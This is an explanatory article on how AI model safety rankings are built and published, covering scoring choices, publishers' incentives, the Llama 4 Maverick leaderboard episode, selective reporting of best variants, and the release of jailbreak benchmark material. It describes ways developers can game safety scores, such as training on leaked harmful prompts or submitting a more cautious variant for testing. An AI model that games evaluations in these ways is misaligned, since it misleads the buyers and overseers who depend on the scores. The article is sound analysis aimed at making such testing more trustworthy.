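# Independence and transparency of published AI model safety rankings and benchmark scores

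## What a safety ranking is and who publishes one

A safety ranking is a published table that orders AI models by measured safety behaviour. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The behaviour measured is usually whether a model refuses to help with something harmful. Some publishers also measure whether an agent cheats at its task, or whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. One of the newest rankings is the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The company, whose business is comparing AI models, launched the index on 1 December to help users and decision-makers choose between models.

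Readers of such a table see a name, a score and a position. Getting from the model to that position takes five steps, and the publisher makes choices at each one.

### From one prompt to a rank

Take two invented models, Alder and Birch, and a publisher that wants to know which is safer.

The publisher first chooses the prompts that make up the test suite. Suppose the suite holds 100 harmful requests, such as "Write a text message from a bank that gets the reader to send back their card number," and 100 harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how bank-text scams work. The choice of prompts determines what "safe" means in the finished table. Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because it considered the correct response in those areas a matter of judgment, so a badly biased model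 could still rank first on its index.

Next, the publisher sends the prompts to the system under test, which includes the model version, its settings, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) and any filters around the model. If Alder's developer runs a filter that stops fraud requests before they reach the model, and the publisher runs Birch on its own machines without a filter, the table compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Artificial Analysis deliberately does something similar. It queries proprietary models through their developers' endpoints and runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. It chose this setup because a motivated attacker could access the models in the same way.

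The publisher then collects the raw outputs, which are the full responses before any scoring. Alder's output is a refusal to help with fraud. Birch's output also starts with a refusal, but then includes a "sample for staff training" that is a usable scam text.

A judge, either a person or another AI model, then applies a scoring rule to each response. If the rule is "safe if the response contains a refusal", both models pass. If the rule is "unsafe if a fraudster could use the response as it stands", Birch fails.

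The last step is to calculate the scores. If the publisher adopts the stricter rule and the judge marks 4 of Alder's 100 responses to harmful prompts as unsafe and 9 of Birch's, the unsafe-response rates are 4% and 9%, and Alder ranks first. But Alder also refuses 30 of the 100 harmless requests, while Birch refuses only 5. Many publishers penalize this, which is called over-refusal, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. If the publisher gives equal weight to the percentage of safe responses and the percentage of harmless requests answered, Alder scores (96 + 70) / 2 = 83 and Birch scores (91 + 95) / 2 = 93. Birch now ranks first, although the responses are the same. Alder regains the lead only if the harmful requests carry more than five sixths of the weight. Artificial Analysis combines the two rates in a similar way, with extra weight on refusals.

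### Transparency and independence

A ranking is transparent to the extent that an outsider can check each of the five steps, which means obtaining the prompts, identifying the exact system that answered them, reading the raw outputs, reapplying the scoring rule and redoing the calculations. Publishers may have legitimate reasons for withholding some of this material. Gray Swan, the security vendor behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but licenses its charts and their data for reuse.

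A ranking is independent if its publisher neither gains nor loses by the result. Nearly every publisher in this field calls its work independent, so the word alone doesn't help a reader much. The non-profit FAR.AI used it for its own table in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Gray Swan uses it for its evaluations, and iAfrica applied it to Gray Swan's tracker in the headline *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

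A safety ranking can be largely transparent without being independent. Ubicloud, a cloud company, scored models on established public benchmarks and published its formula, which converts every result so that higher means safer, averages the results within each of five dimensions, and weights the dimensions equally. It found that open models match the frontier baseline on those tests. Ubicloud has an obvious reason to welcome this result, since it rents out computing and customers can run open models, but not closed ones, on rented machines. The comparison is also affected by Ubicloud's rule of giving no credit for a harmful prompt that a provider's filter blocks before the model sees it. That may well be the right rule for somebody who plans to run a model without such a filter. Ubicloud states the rule and reports the blocked prompts separately, so a reader who disagrees can take them into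 account.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The institute is a non-profit with no product that a good or bad grade would help to sell. Seven outside experts read the evidence and assigned letter grades, each choosing their own weights. The institute published the evidence and the averages but keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can work out how Anthropic came to 2.66 and OpenAI to 2.28. The index's independence is mainly financial. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, so a company can earn credit partly by agreeing with a view about where AI should go.

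Who paid for a safety ranking matters even when anyone can check the published work. Released files show only the tests the publisher chose to run and publish, not those it dropped because the results were inconvenient. Rerunning thousands of prompts also costs money that most readers will never spend. Independence isn't enough either, since a publisher with no stake in the results can still use a poor scoring rule, and nobody will notice without the raw outputs.

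### Publishers, by what they live on

Most public data on model safety comes from developers testing the models they sell, according to iAfrica. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, for example, describes how the company and outside groups test its models. Developers also choose which results to report. Almost all the leading ones publish capability scores, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks lags well behind, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

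Security vendors make their money from tests, audits or protection software, so a ranking that shows many unsafe models helps their business. Gray Swan's tracker, with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, is the current example of a vendor ranking. The commercial interest is easier to see in a smaller case, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025). Its author ran the tests with a product called Aymara AI, thanked two collaborators for helping to develop it, and concluded that the results highlight the need for "tools like Aymara AI". The measurements may be sound, but the conclusion would probably have been the same whatever they showed.

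Analytics companies make money by selling information about the market. Artificial Analysis (2025), for example, published the highlights of its quarterly report for free and kept the full version for subscribers. Such a company needs people to trust its rankings and has no obvious reason to favour one model over another. But Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index alongside a risk taxonomy that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from about two dozen other organisations. Several of these partners build models, and others, including Gray Swan and HiddenLayer, sell AI security. Artificial Analysis also writes that its industry partners identified the harms of most concern, which gave them some influence over the choice of prompts.

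Non-profits depend on grants and donations. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four models by how much it costs to break them, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard where the organisation posts its own evaluations. Neither group needs a particular model to rank first. But both exist because their staff and donors think AI is dangerous, and alarming results make fundraising easier. This incentive is weaker than a sales target, but readers should know about it.

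Some safety rankings come from industry consortia, which depend on their members. MLCommons publishes AILuminate, which grades chat models, and warns in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that good grades are relative. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists organisations including Google, Meta's FAIR laboratory, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as universities and smaller firms. The consortium's participants therefore include companies whose models it may grade. These companies bring expertise that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in a test they can pass.

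Universities are funded by public money, fees and research grants, and academics need publications. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford (2024), ranked 24 models on five benchmarks. More recently, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, on a University of Toronto site, scores models from 0 to 100 on several dimensions and weights them equally in an overall grade. One of the papers behind its method tests whether models lean democratic or authoritarian, a kind of test that Artificial Analysis leaves out. Both groups could be competent and honest and still rank the same models differently.

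Taxes fund government institutes, which have no commercial stake but often depend on developers for early access to models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) documents one case in which Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of a model to test. External groups shared summaries of their first findings with the company, which compared them with its own investigations. Testing of this kind can produce better evidence than an outsider can get from a public endpoint. However, the results cover only one developer's model, so a buyer can't use them to rank five suppliers.

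### Rankings of models and grades of companies

Journalists easily confuse rankings of models with rankings of the companies that make them. The prominent example of a company ranking is the Future of Life Institute's index, which in July 2026 rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four of the indicators are model benchmarks: two from Stanford's HELM project, one called TrustLLM and one set from the Center for AI Safety. The others cover topics such as whistleblowing policies, watermarking, military use, bug bounties and strategies for existential risk.

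The two kinds of measurement can give conflicting results. The institute credited Alibaba Cloud with "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" but gave the company a D- overall, in part because it has published no safety framework. A hospital choosing a chatbot for its reception desk probably cares more about how the model responds to patients, while an investor or a legislator may care more about the company's overall grade.

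A company grade can be transparent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the documents in which twelve companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria and gives the score, supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, so anyone who thinks a score is unfair can look up the passage and dispute it. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The grades cover only written commitments, which the paper acknowledges may not reflect what the companies do, and the grading involved no model testing.

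### Who uses rankings, and how much they trust them

Publishers mention buyers more than any other users. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) presents a model scorecard to security leaders who must decide which models their organisations may use. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, similarly described firms that host an open-weight model themselves and so want to know how it behaves by default. Kolter also hopes the tracker will set off a "race to the top" among developers.

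Developers watch these tables. Anthropic and Google cite Artificial Analysis's capability index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Journalists also report on them. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the previous edition of its ranking. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to use assessments like theirs to check legal compliance, investors to judge their exposure, firms that build on a model to identify liabilities they might inherit, and campaigners to press for rules.

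Most of this comes from publishers describing the audience they want, and there is little evidence about what users actually do. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers in computer science, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Their paper, *The Trust Paradox*, reports that all eight distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as "weak priors" to shorten the list of candidates before deciding on other grounds. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and seven recognised that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark. The interviewees trusted colleagues more than third-party testers, and third-party testers more than the companies selling the models.

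Eight people are too few to establish how common any of this is, as the paper acknowledges, and the interviews concerned general leaderboards rather than safety rankings. The headline finding that participants went on using leaderboards also overstates what at least some of them did. Five of the eight had little or no prior awareness of leaderboards, and the paper recorded only three as using them to filter candidates. It is safer to conclude that researchers who consult leaderboards treat them as a rough first cut, and that many others ask a friend.

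Seven of these eight researchers tested models by hand, which works well enough for judging whether a model writes good code. Buyers who want to judge safety have a harder task because dangerous failures can be rare. If a model gives an unsafe response to one harmful prompt in a hundred, a buyer who tries ten such prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Someone with a larger test suite has to run the tests, and the buyer has to decide whether to believe them.

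## Find out which system was tested and which results are missing

The same model name in a safety ranking can refer to different systems. The version, the place where the model runs, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools and the filters can all vary, and each can affect the unsafe-response rate. Readers also need to know which systems were tested but left out of the table, because a ranking built from selected results can mislead even if every published figure is correct.

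### What identifies the system under test

Readers first need to know the exact version tested and the date of the test. Developers often sell several versions under one name, and they can put a new version behind an endpoint (the address through which customers query a model) at any time. The new version may refuse more or fewer requests than the old one. Results from pre-release snapshots need special care. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic compared outside testers' findings on its early snapshots with its own results for the final versions. Without that comparison, the findings would have applied only to versions that customers can't use.

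Where the model ran matters because it determines what else was running. A tester can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and somebody else can run the same file a year later. A proprietary model is available only through an endpoint, where the developer may have added instructions or filters that the tester can't see. But companies that host open-weight models sometimes compress the weights to save memory, which can alter the responses, so a result from one host may not hold for another.

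System prompts can change a score a lot, since an instruction to decline illegal requests is itself a safety measure. Testers don't agree on which prompt to use, or whether to use one. SimpleSafetyTests, for example, is a set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence. The responses collected in Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* come from HELM Safety, which gave the models no system prompt, while the test's creators ran each model with two different ones. Two SimpleSafetyTests scores for the same model may therefore differ because of the setup rather than a change in the model.

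Many current models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how long the model works on a request before it responds. More reasoning might help a model recognise a disguised harmful request, but it might also make a harmful response more complete and useful. Because the net effect on safety isn't obvious in advance, a publisher should state the setting and ideally report results for more than one. Even with every setting fixed, a system can respond differently to the same prompt, which MLCommons lists as a source of uncertainty in its AILuminate grades. A publisher should therefore also state how many times it ran each prompt.

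A model with tools can fail in ways that a chatbot without them can't. With a command line, it may be able to carry out a cyberattack rather than just describe one. If it reads web pages, it can come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. A good score for refusing harmful questions is therefore weak evidence of how safely the same model would behave with a browser and a company mailbox.

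Filters are probably the biggest source of confusion in comparisons between open and proprietary models. They are separate programs, often called safety classifiers, that screen requests before they reach the model or responses before they reach the user. A developer can tighten or loosen a filter without changing the model. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is the clearest current example of how much results depend on filters.

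### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis built the index from four public evaluations and one of its own. It lists the public ones as FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether models still refuse when tested with common adversarial techniques.

According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, the FORTRESS benchmark has just over 1,000 adversarial prompts written by experts, 500 of them public. They cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each has a harmless counterpart that tests for over-refusal. Stanford AIMS's *OR-Bench* describes a benchmark of harmless but sensitive prompts that models tend to refuse, along with a set of toxic prompts that they should refuse. The "AA" in the component names presumably marks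 Artificial Analysis's own version of each test, so a reader should check that the prompts, settings and scoring match before comparing a FORTRESS-AA score with one from Scale AI's leaderboard.

The index covers a small part of the risk taxonomy published with it. At launch, it includes offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and the weapons just mentioned. Artificial Analysis has put off all of data protection, including disclosure of personal information, saying that context plays a large role there. It has also put off deception, sycophancy, malicious tool calls and non-consensual sexual imagery. The omission of non-consensual sexual imagery is surprising because the index is meant to cover harms that nearly everyone condemns. It may have been left out because text prompts test it poorly.

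Because of these limits, the index has almost no useful information for a bank worried about a chatbot revealing account details, or for a firm whose agents can send email. Either buyer might still see a model near the top and assume it is safe for their purpose.

The index tests proprietary models through their developers' endpoints but open-weight models without safety classifiers, to match what a motivated attacker could reach. The choice is sound for that purpose, because an attacker who wants help with a nerve agent can download an open model and run it without a classifier, but normally has to use a proprietary model through its endpoint, with any filters the developer has added. If open models score lower under these conditions, they are the easier source of help for the attacker.

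The setup may even overstate the safety of open models. The condition Artificial Analysis describes removes only the classifiers, but someone who has the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. A low score for an open model is therefore a sign of misuse risk, but a high score is weaker evidence that a determined person would fail to misuse it.

A gap between open and proprietary models on this index doesn't show that developers trained the open models less carefully. Suppose a proprietary model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and its filter stops 15 of the other 20, for a refusal rate of 95% on the index. An open model that refuses 85 with no filter would score 85% and rank lower, although its training to refuse worked better. With a filter that also stopped three quarters of the requests it didn't refuse, the open model would score about 96%.

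A company also can't use the gap to predict how an open model will perform behind its own filter, or how a proprietary model will perform when bought through a cloud reseller whose filters differ from the developer's. The best evidence for those buyers would be separate figures for refusals by the model and refusals by the API, the software interface in front of it. Artificial Analysis discusses this distinction under "How did models refuse?" in its launch article, a section worth reading before the main chart when comparing open and proprietary models. Ubicloud's opposite rule, which gives no credit when a provider's filter blocks a prompt, helps explain how it could find open models level with the frontier.

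The launch chart also shows only 26 of 56 models. The model in fifth place on the chart could be as low as 35th overall if the 30 omitted models all scored higher. The launch article keeps the results of 1 December, while the live leaderboard changes as new models are added, so a rank quoted from the index needs a date and the number of models compared.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of missing results comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their responses and doesn't measure safety. It began at UC Berkeley and launched in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site's operators, LMArena, turn millions of these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport. It gives each competitor i a strength π(i), and the probability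 that i beats j is π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). Two models that have never been compared directly can still be ranked through their results against shared opponents.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one called Maverick appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry was for "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and many users assumed this was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that they noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled responses that voters had seen. When LMArena then tested the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also cautioned that the score differences between models are often marginal.

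heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta didn't hide the word "experimental" and that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. But Meta didn't say that the result belonged to a different model from the one it was giving away. LMArena wrote in a statement, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to tighten its policies.

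A careful reader could therefore spot the problem from the full version name alone, but couldn't tell from it how many other versions Meta had tried.

### The private variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published an estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard statistics, prompts sent to Cohere's models, and 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. The data covered 243 models from 42 providers. To find out who owned the anonymous models, the researchers asked each one who had made it and accepted the answer if it was consistent. They acknowledge that this method may have misattributed some models.

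Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Reka, a small company, had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. The scores of unreleased variants never appeared in public, so a company could try many versions and release only the one that voters liked best. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one provider that tested 27 variants before releasing a single model, which ranked second.

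Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models and thought they appeared in too few battles. The paper discloses this. Cohere's interest is a reason to check the argument closely, but the central point about selection doesn't depend on who makes it.

### Why the best of ten looks better than it is

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Their scores will still differ, because each score comes from a limited number of votes or prompts. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, each variant has about a 16% chance of scoring more than one σ too high by luck. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.84^10, or roughly 82%.

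A developer that tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the best score should expect that score to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. This is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, 10 × ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^9 dz ≈ 1.54, where φ is the density and Φ is the cumulative probability. The figure is 0.56 for two variants, 1.87 for twenty and 2.25 for fifty, so the first few hidden attempts inflate the score the most.

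When a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best safety result, chance lowers the published rate of unsafe responses. Suppose ten variants each have a true unsafe-response rate of 5%, and each is tested on its own random set of 400 prompts. The standard deviation of the measured rates is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points, and the best variant will show a rate of about 3.3%. The published rate is then about a third below the true rate, although all ten variants are equally safe.

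Variants of one model usually answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the advantage. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain shrinks to 1.54 × σ × √(1 − ρ), or about 1.1σ when ρ is 0.5. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen variant again on fresh prompts and publish only the second result. Combining the fresh results with the old ones helps less, because half of the original overstatement remains if the two batches are the same size.

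### How large the effect was, and LMArena's reply

Singh and colleagues simulated the process with variants whose average Arena score was 1200. They also showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer could test variants privately and pick the best one. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation between variants would be about 65 points in the first case and about 27 in the second.

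LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the spread determined the result. This criticism is fair. The simulation demonstrates the direction of the bias but can't establish its size on the real site. LMArena estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

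In a small experiment, the researchers had also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to LMArena without saying they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped.

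Noise alone can raise a developer's published score if the developer publishes only the best of several results. The intervals were roughly 21 points on either side. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would gain about 17 points. That is much less than 100 points and close to LMArena's estimate, but it would still move a model up several places on a leaderboard where four models fit into a gap of 17 points.

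LMArena made a better point about variants that really differ. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the one people prefer, users benefit from that choice, and the model's higher score is partly deserved. This defence works only if the developer releases the version it tested and fresh votes decide the final score. It doesn't cover Maverick, because the released version was not the one tested.

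The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether some companies had privileges. LMArena had published rules for pre-release testing in March 2024 and said that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also counted nine pre-release models from Cohere, including image models, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Yet it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't. If only some providers knew they could do this, the policy could have favoured them even if nobody intended it to.

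In its first public response to the criticism, LMArena said it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it didn't address cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside every top model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of those it didn't release.

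### Unequal data and retired models

The paper's other complaints concern access to data and the removal of models. Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the Arena's data. LMArena disputed a claim that open models accounted for only 8.8%, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from different definitions of "open". The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% in total.

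To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI model as judge, the version without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data in its training mix beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a general test outside the Arena, fell slightly. LMArena answered that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge isn't representative of live human voting. That may well be right, but many safety tests also use fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment may apply more directly to them than to Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard it was meant to criticise.

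The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had only 47. The share of models affected was modestly lower for proprietary models (80%) than for open-weight (87.8%) and open-source (89%) ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, when the mix of tasks changed, altered the final ranking. A safety publisher creates a similar problem if it replaces easy prompts with harder ones but keeps the old scores of models it no longer tests.

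### What carries over to safety rankings

This dispute doesn't show that anyone has manipulated a safety ranking. Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, its points can't be converted into an unsafe-response rate, and most safety publishers don't run a public arena where developers can enter anonymous models. But selective publication can also bias safety results, as it can with any noisy score that someone can choose not to publish.

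Developers can run the public half of FORTRESS on every candidate in their own laboratories and report the best result, without the publisher's cooperation. Because some customers dislike refusals, developers also have a commercial reason to submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more permissive one, which would repeat the Maverick episode in another form. A safety publisher that runs its prompts only once will never find out that a good score was lucky, whereas Chatbot Arena collects new votes every day that can reveal this.

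### Questions to ask about missing results

The publisher should list every system it tested, including any it left out of the published results, and explain the omissions. It should also say whether a sponsor or customer chose the models or developers volunteered them, because developers who expect a bad result have a reason not to volunteer.

LMArena's September 2025 policy still let a developer test several unreleased variants anonymously on Chatbot Arena, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating had settled. The developer could also choose the system prompt for a public model. By then LMArena had improved its reporting by marking scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes came in, and by keeping a public list of retired models. But the policy didn't require anyone to disclose how many variants were tested privately. Singh and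 colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawals, permanent publication of every score and a limit of perhaps three variants at a time. A safety publisher could easily adopt all of these rules.

*Did anyone see the scores before publication?* Showing developers a draft is useful because they may notice that the publisher queried the wrong version or misconfigured a setting. But developers will contest a score that is too low and stay quiet about one that is too high, so only the low scores get corrected. Readers should ask who saw the draft, whether any score changed afterwards, and whether the publisher repeated the tests for every model or only for those whose developers complained.

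Someone who tests a proprietary model from outside is usually a customer and has to accept the developer's terms of service, which may forbid attempts to get around safeguards, large-scale automated querying or the publication of comparative results. A safety test that includes jailbreaks looks much like the abuse these rules are meant to prevent, and the developer can close the tester's account. The publisher may then drop the model, use milder attacks on it or complete only part of the test suite. Open-weight licences can also contain restrictions, but a developer can't cut off a copy already on the tester's machine, so such gaps in testing are more likely for proprietary models.

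Publishers can avoid the problem by getting permission, though permission may come with conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reports that outside evaluators of its models used API access with settings that prevent the company from storing the content. This protects the test, since a developer that keeps the prompts could later train on them. An ordinary customer may not be offered the same settings. A publisher should say which terms applied to each model, whether the developer gave permission, and whether that permission gave the developer any right to delay or block the results.

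## Check which parts of the test were released

A complete release of a safety test consists of the prompts, the attacks applied to them, the raw outputs, the judge's instructions, the code, the settings and the date of the run. Each missing part prevents readers from making a different check.

### What each part is for

Prompts show what the publisher counted as harmful. A bank can look for account fraud among them, and anyone can see whether 500 prompts are just 50 requests worded ten ways each. A reader who has only the category names can't tell whether a model scored well because it is careful or because the requests were easy to recognise as harmful.

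The attacks determine how hard the test was and whether it was equally hard for every model. In its Jailbreak Benchmark, MLCommons wraps harmful prompts in known jailbreaks and measures how much more often a model then gives an unsafe response. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) discloses that one attack used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, to write its prompts, and that Qwen was also one of the eight models tested. Qwen may therefore have faced prompts that suited its weaknesses. MLCommons noticed the overlap after running the tests and kept both the model and the attack. An outsider would have struggled to find the problem, because MLCommons doesn't name its attacks.

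Readers can at least follow the estimate of how much the suspect attack affected Qwen's results. That attack supplied about one eleventh of Qwen's responses under attack. Suppose all of those were unsafe and Qwen's overall unsafe-response rate was R. The other ten attacks then had an average rate of (11R − 1)/10, so dropping the suspect attack would lower the rate by at most (1 − R)/10. For a rate of 40%, that is 6 percentage points. Maple and colleagues conclude that the grade wouldn't change. But they also tuned the attacks on Qwen and two other models, and the calculation leaves that out. Nobody can estimate the effect of the tuning without the attacks and the responses.

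Raw outputs are probably the most valuable part of a release, because outsiders can't check any verdict without them. A reader who has them can apply the scoring rule again, try a different rule, or discover that the publisher counted an error message as a refusal. Stanford's HELM Safety released its transcripts, so anybody can do this. Running the prompts again is a poor substitute for the original outputs, since the model may respond differently the second time, or its developer may have withdrawn it.

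The judge's instructions define what a verdict means. In the specialised advice category of MLCommons' AILuminate, a response passes if it is a refusal or includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is right (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A hospital unaware of this rule might take a good grade there as a sign that the model's medical advice is sound. A reader without the instructions can still disagree with a verdict, but can't tell whether the judge made a mistake or correctly followed a strange rule.

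A test's code records decisions that nobody thought to describe, such as what happens when a model returns an empty response. Without the code, a reader who tries to recompute the score has to guess them. MLCommons has put ModelBench, the program that runs AILuminate, on GitHub, but keeps the make-up of the judge secret.

Publishing the settings and run date lets others repeat the test or work out why a repeat gave a different result. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) point out that the same open-weight model can behave differently when run with different programs. They also ask for the run date, since a provider can change the model offered under the same name. Dates matter for open-weight models too. MLCommons selected ten for its Jailbreak Benchmark but finished testing only eight, because the hosting company, Together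 AI, changed its service soon after the selection.

### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi started with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't decide which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, which are the programs that give a model its tools and control when it stops, and the version label on the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

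They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on five fields. Each field earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, and the other four introduced older tests with fixed questions.

| Field | What the auditors looked for | Mean of 8 agent papers | Mean of 4 fixed-question papers |
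|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, number of attempts, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Counts of named failure types, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

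AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight exactly specified its software environment. The auditors asked for a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents, but several papers gave only a label, which the owner can later attach to a different environment. The auditors found omissions but no false statements. They therefore recommend that testing software automatically record each run, and that leaderboards show the five field scores beside each result.

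These figures are rough because one auditor read each paper once and applied the rules unevenly. SWE-bench lost half a point on inference settings for not naming the program that ran its open model, while AgentBench left out the same detail and got full marks. The paper also attributes part of the gap between the two groups to the harness field, but leaving that field out lowers the agent average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. All twelve benchmarks measure capability, so the audit can't establish how much safety rankings disclose.

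Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call disclosure "a necessary but not sufficient condition for trustworthiness", because a paper could score 1 on every field and still have used the wrong test or a contaminated one. Their schema also has no field for raw outputs, so a safety publisher could earn full marks without releasing any responses.

### Why publishers hide prompts

Test makers usually keep prompts private to prevent contamination, which happens when public prompts get into a model's training data. A developer may include them by accident, when it collects text from the web, or on purpose, to get a better score. The model then does better on those prompts than on similar new ones. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap on question-answering benchmarks, and a finding that GPT-4 could supply masked answers from MMLU, a general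 knowledge test, in 57% of cases. Both results concern tests of knowledge, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

Safety tests are probably less vulnerable to accidental contamination than exam-style tests, because leaked harmful requests usually appear without a refusal, whereas leaked exam questions often appear with their answers. Safety tests are probably more vulnerable to deliberate contamination, because a developer who has the harmful prompts already knows that the correct response to nearly all of them is to refuse, and can easily train a model to do so. The unsafe-response rate would then fall even if the model still complied with the same requests when they were reworded.

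Releasing attack prompts carries a separate risk, because attackers can reuse a jailbreak template that works. A blunt request for bomb instructions teaches them nothing. Once a template is public, the developer of a proprietary model can update the model or its filters. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so a template that works on those copies will keep working. Releasing raw outputs can be even more dangerous, since an unsafe response to a question about nerve agents may contain the dangerous information.

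The case for secrecy is strong because publishing test material can spoil the test and help attackers, and the publisher can't take it back. Maple and colleagues also cite BenchRisk, a study several of them worked on, which found that most public benchmarks have almost no useful life.

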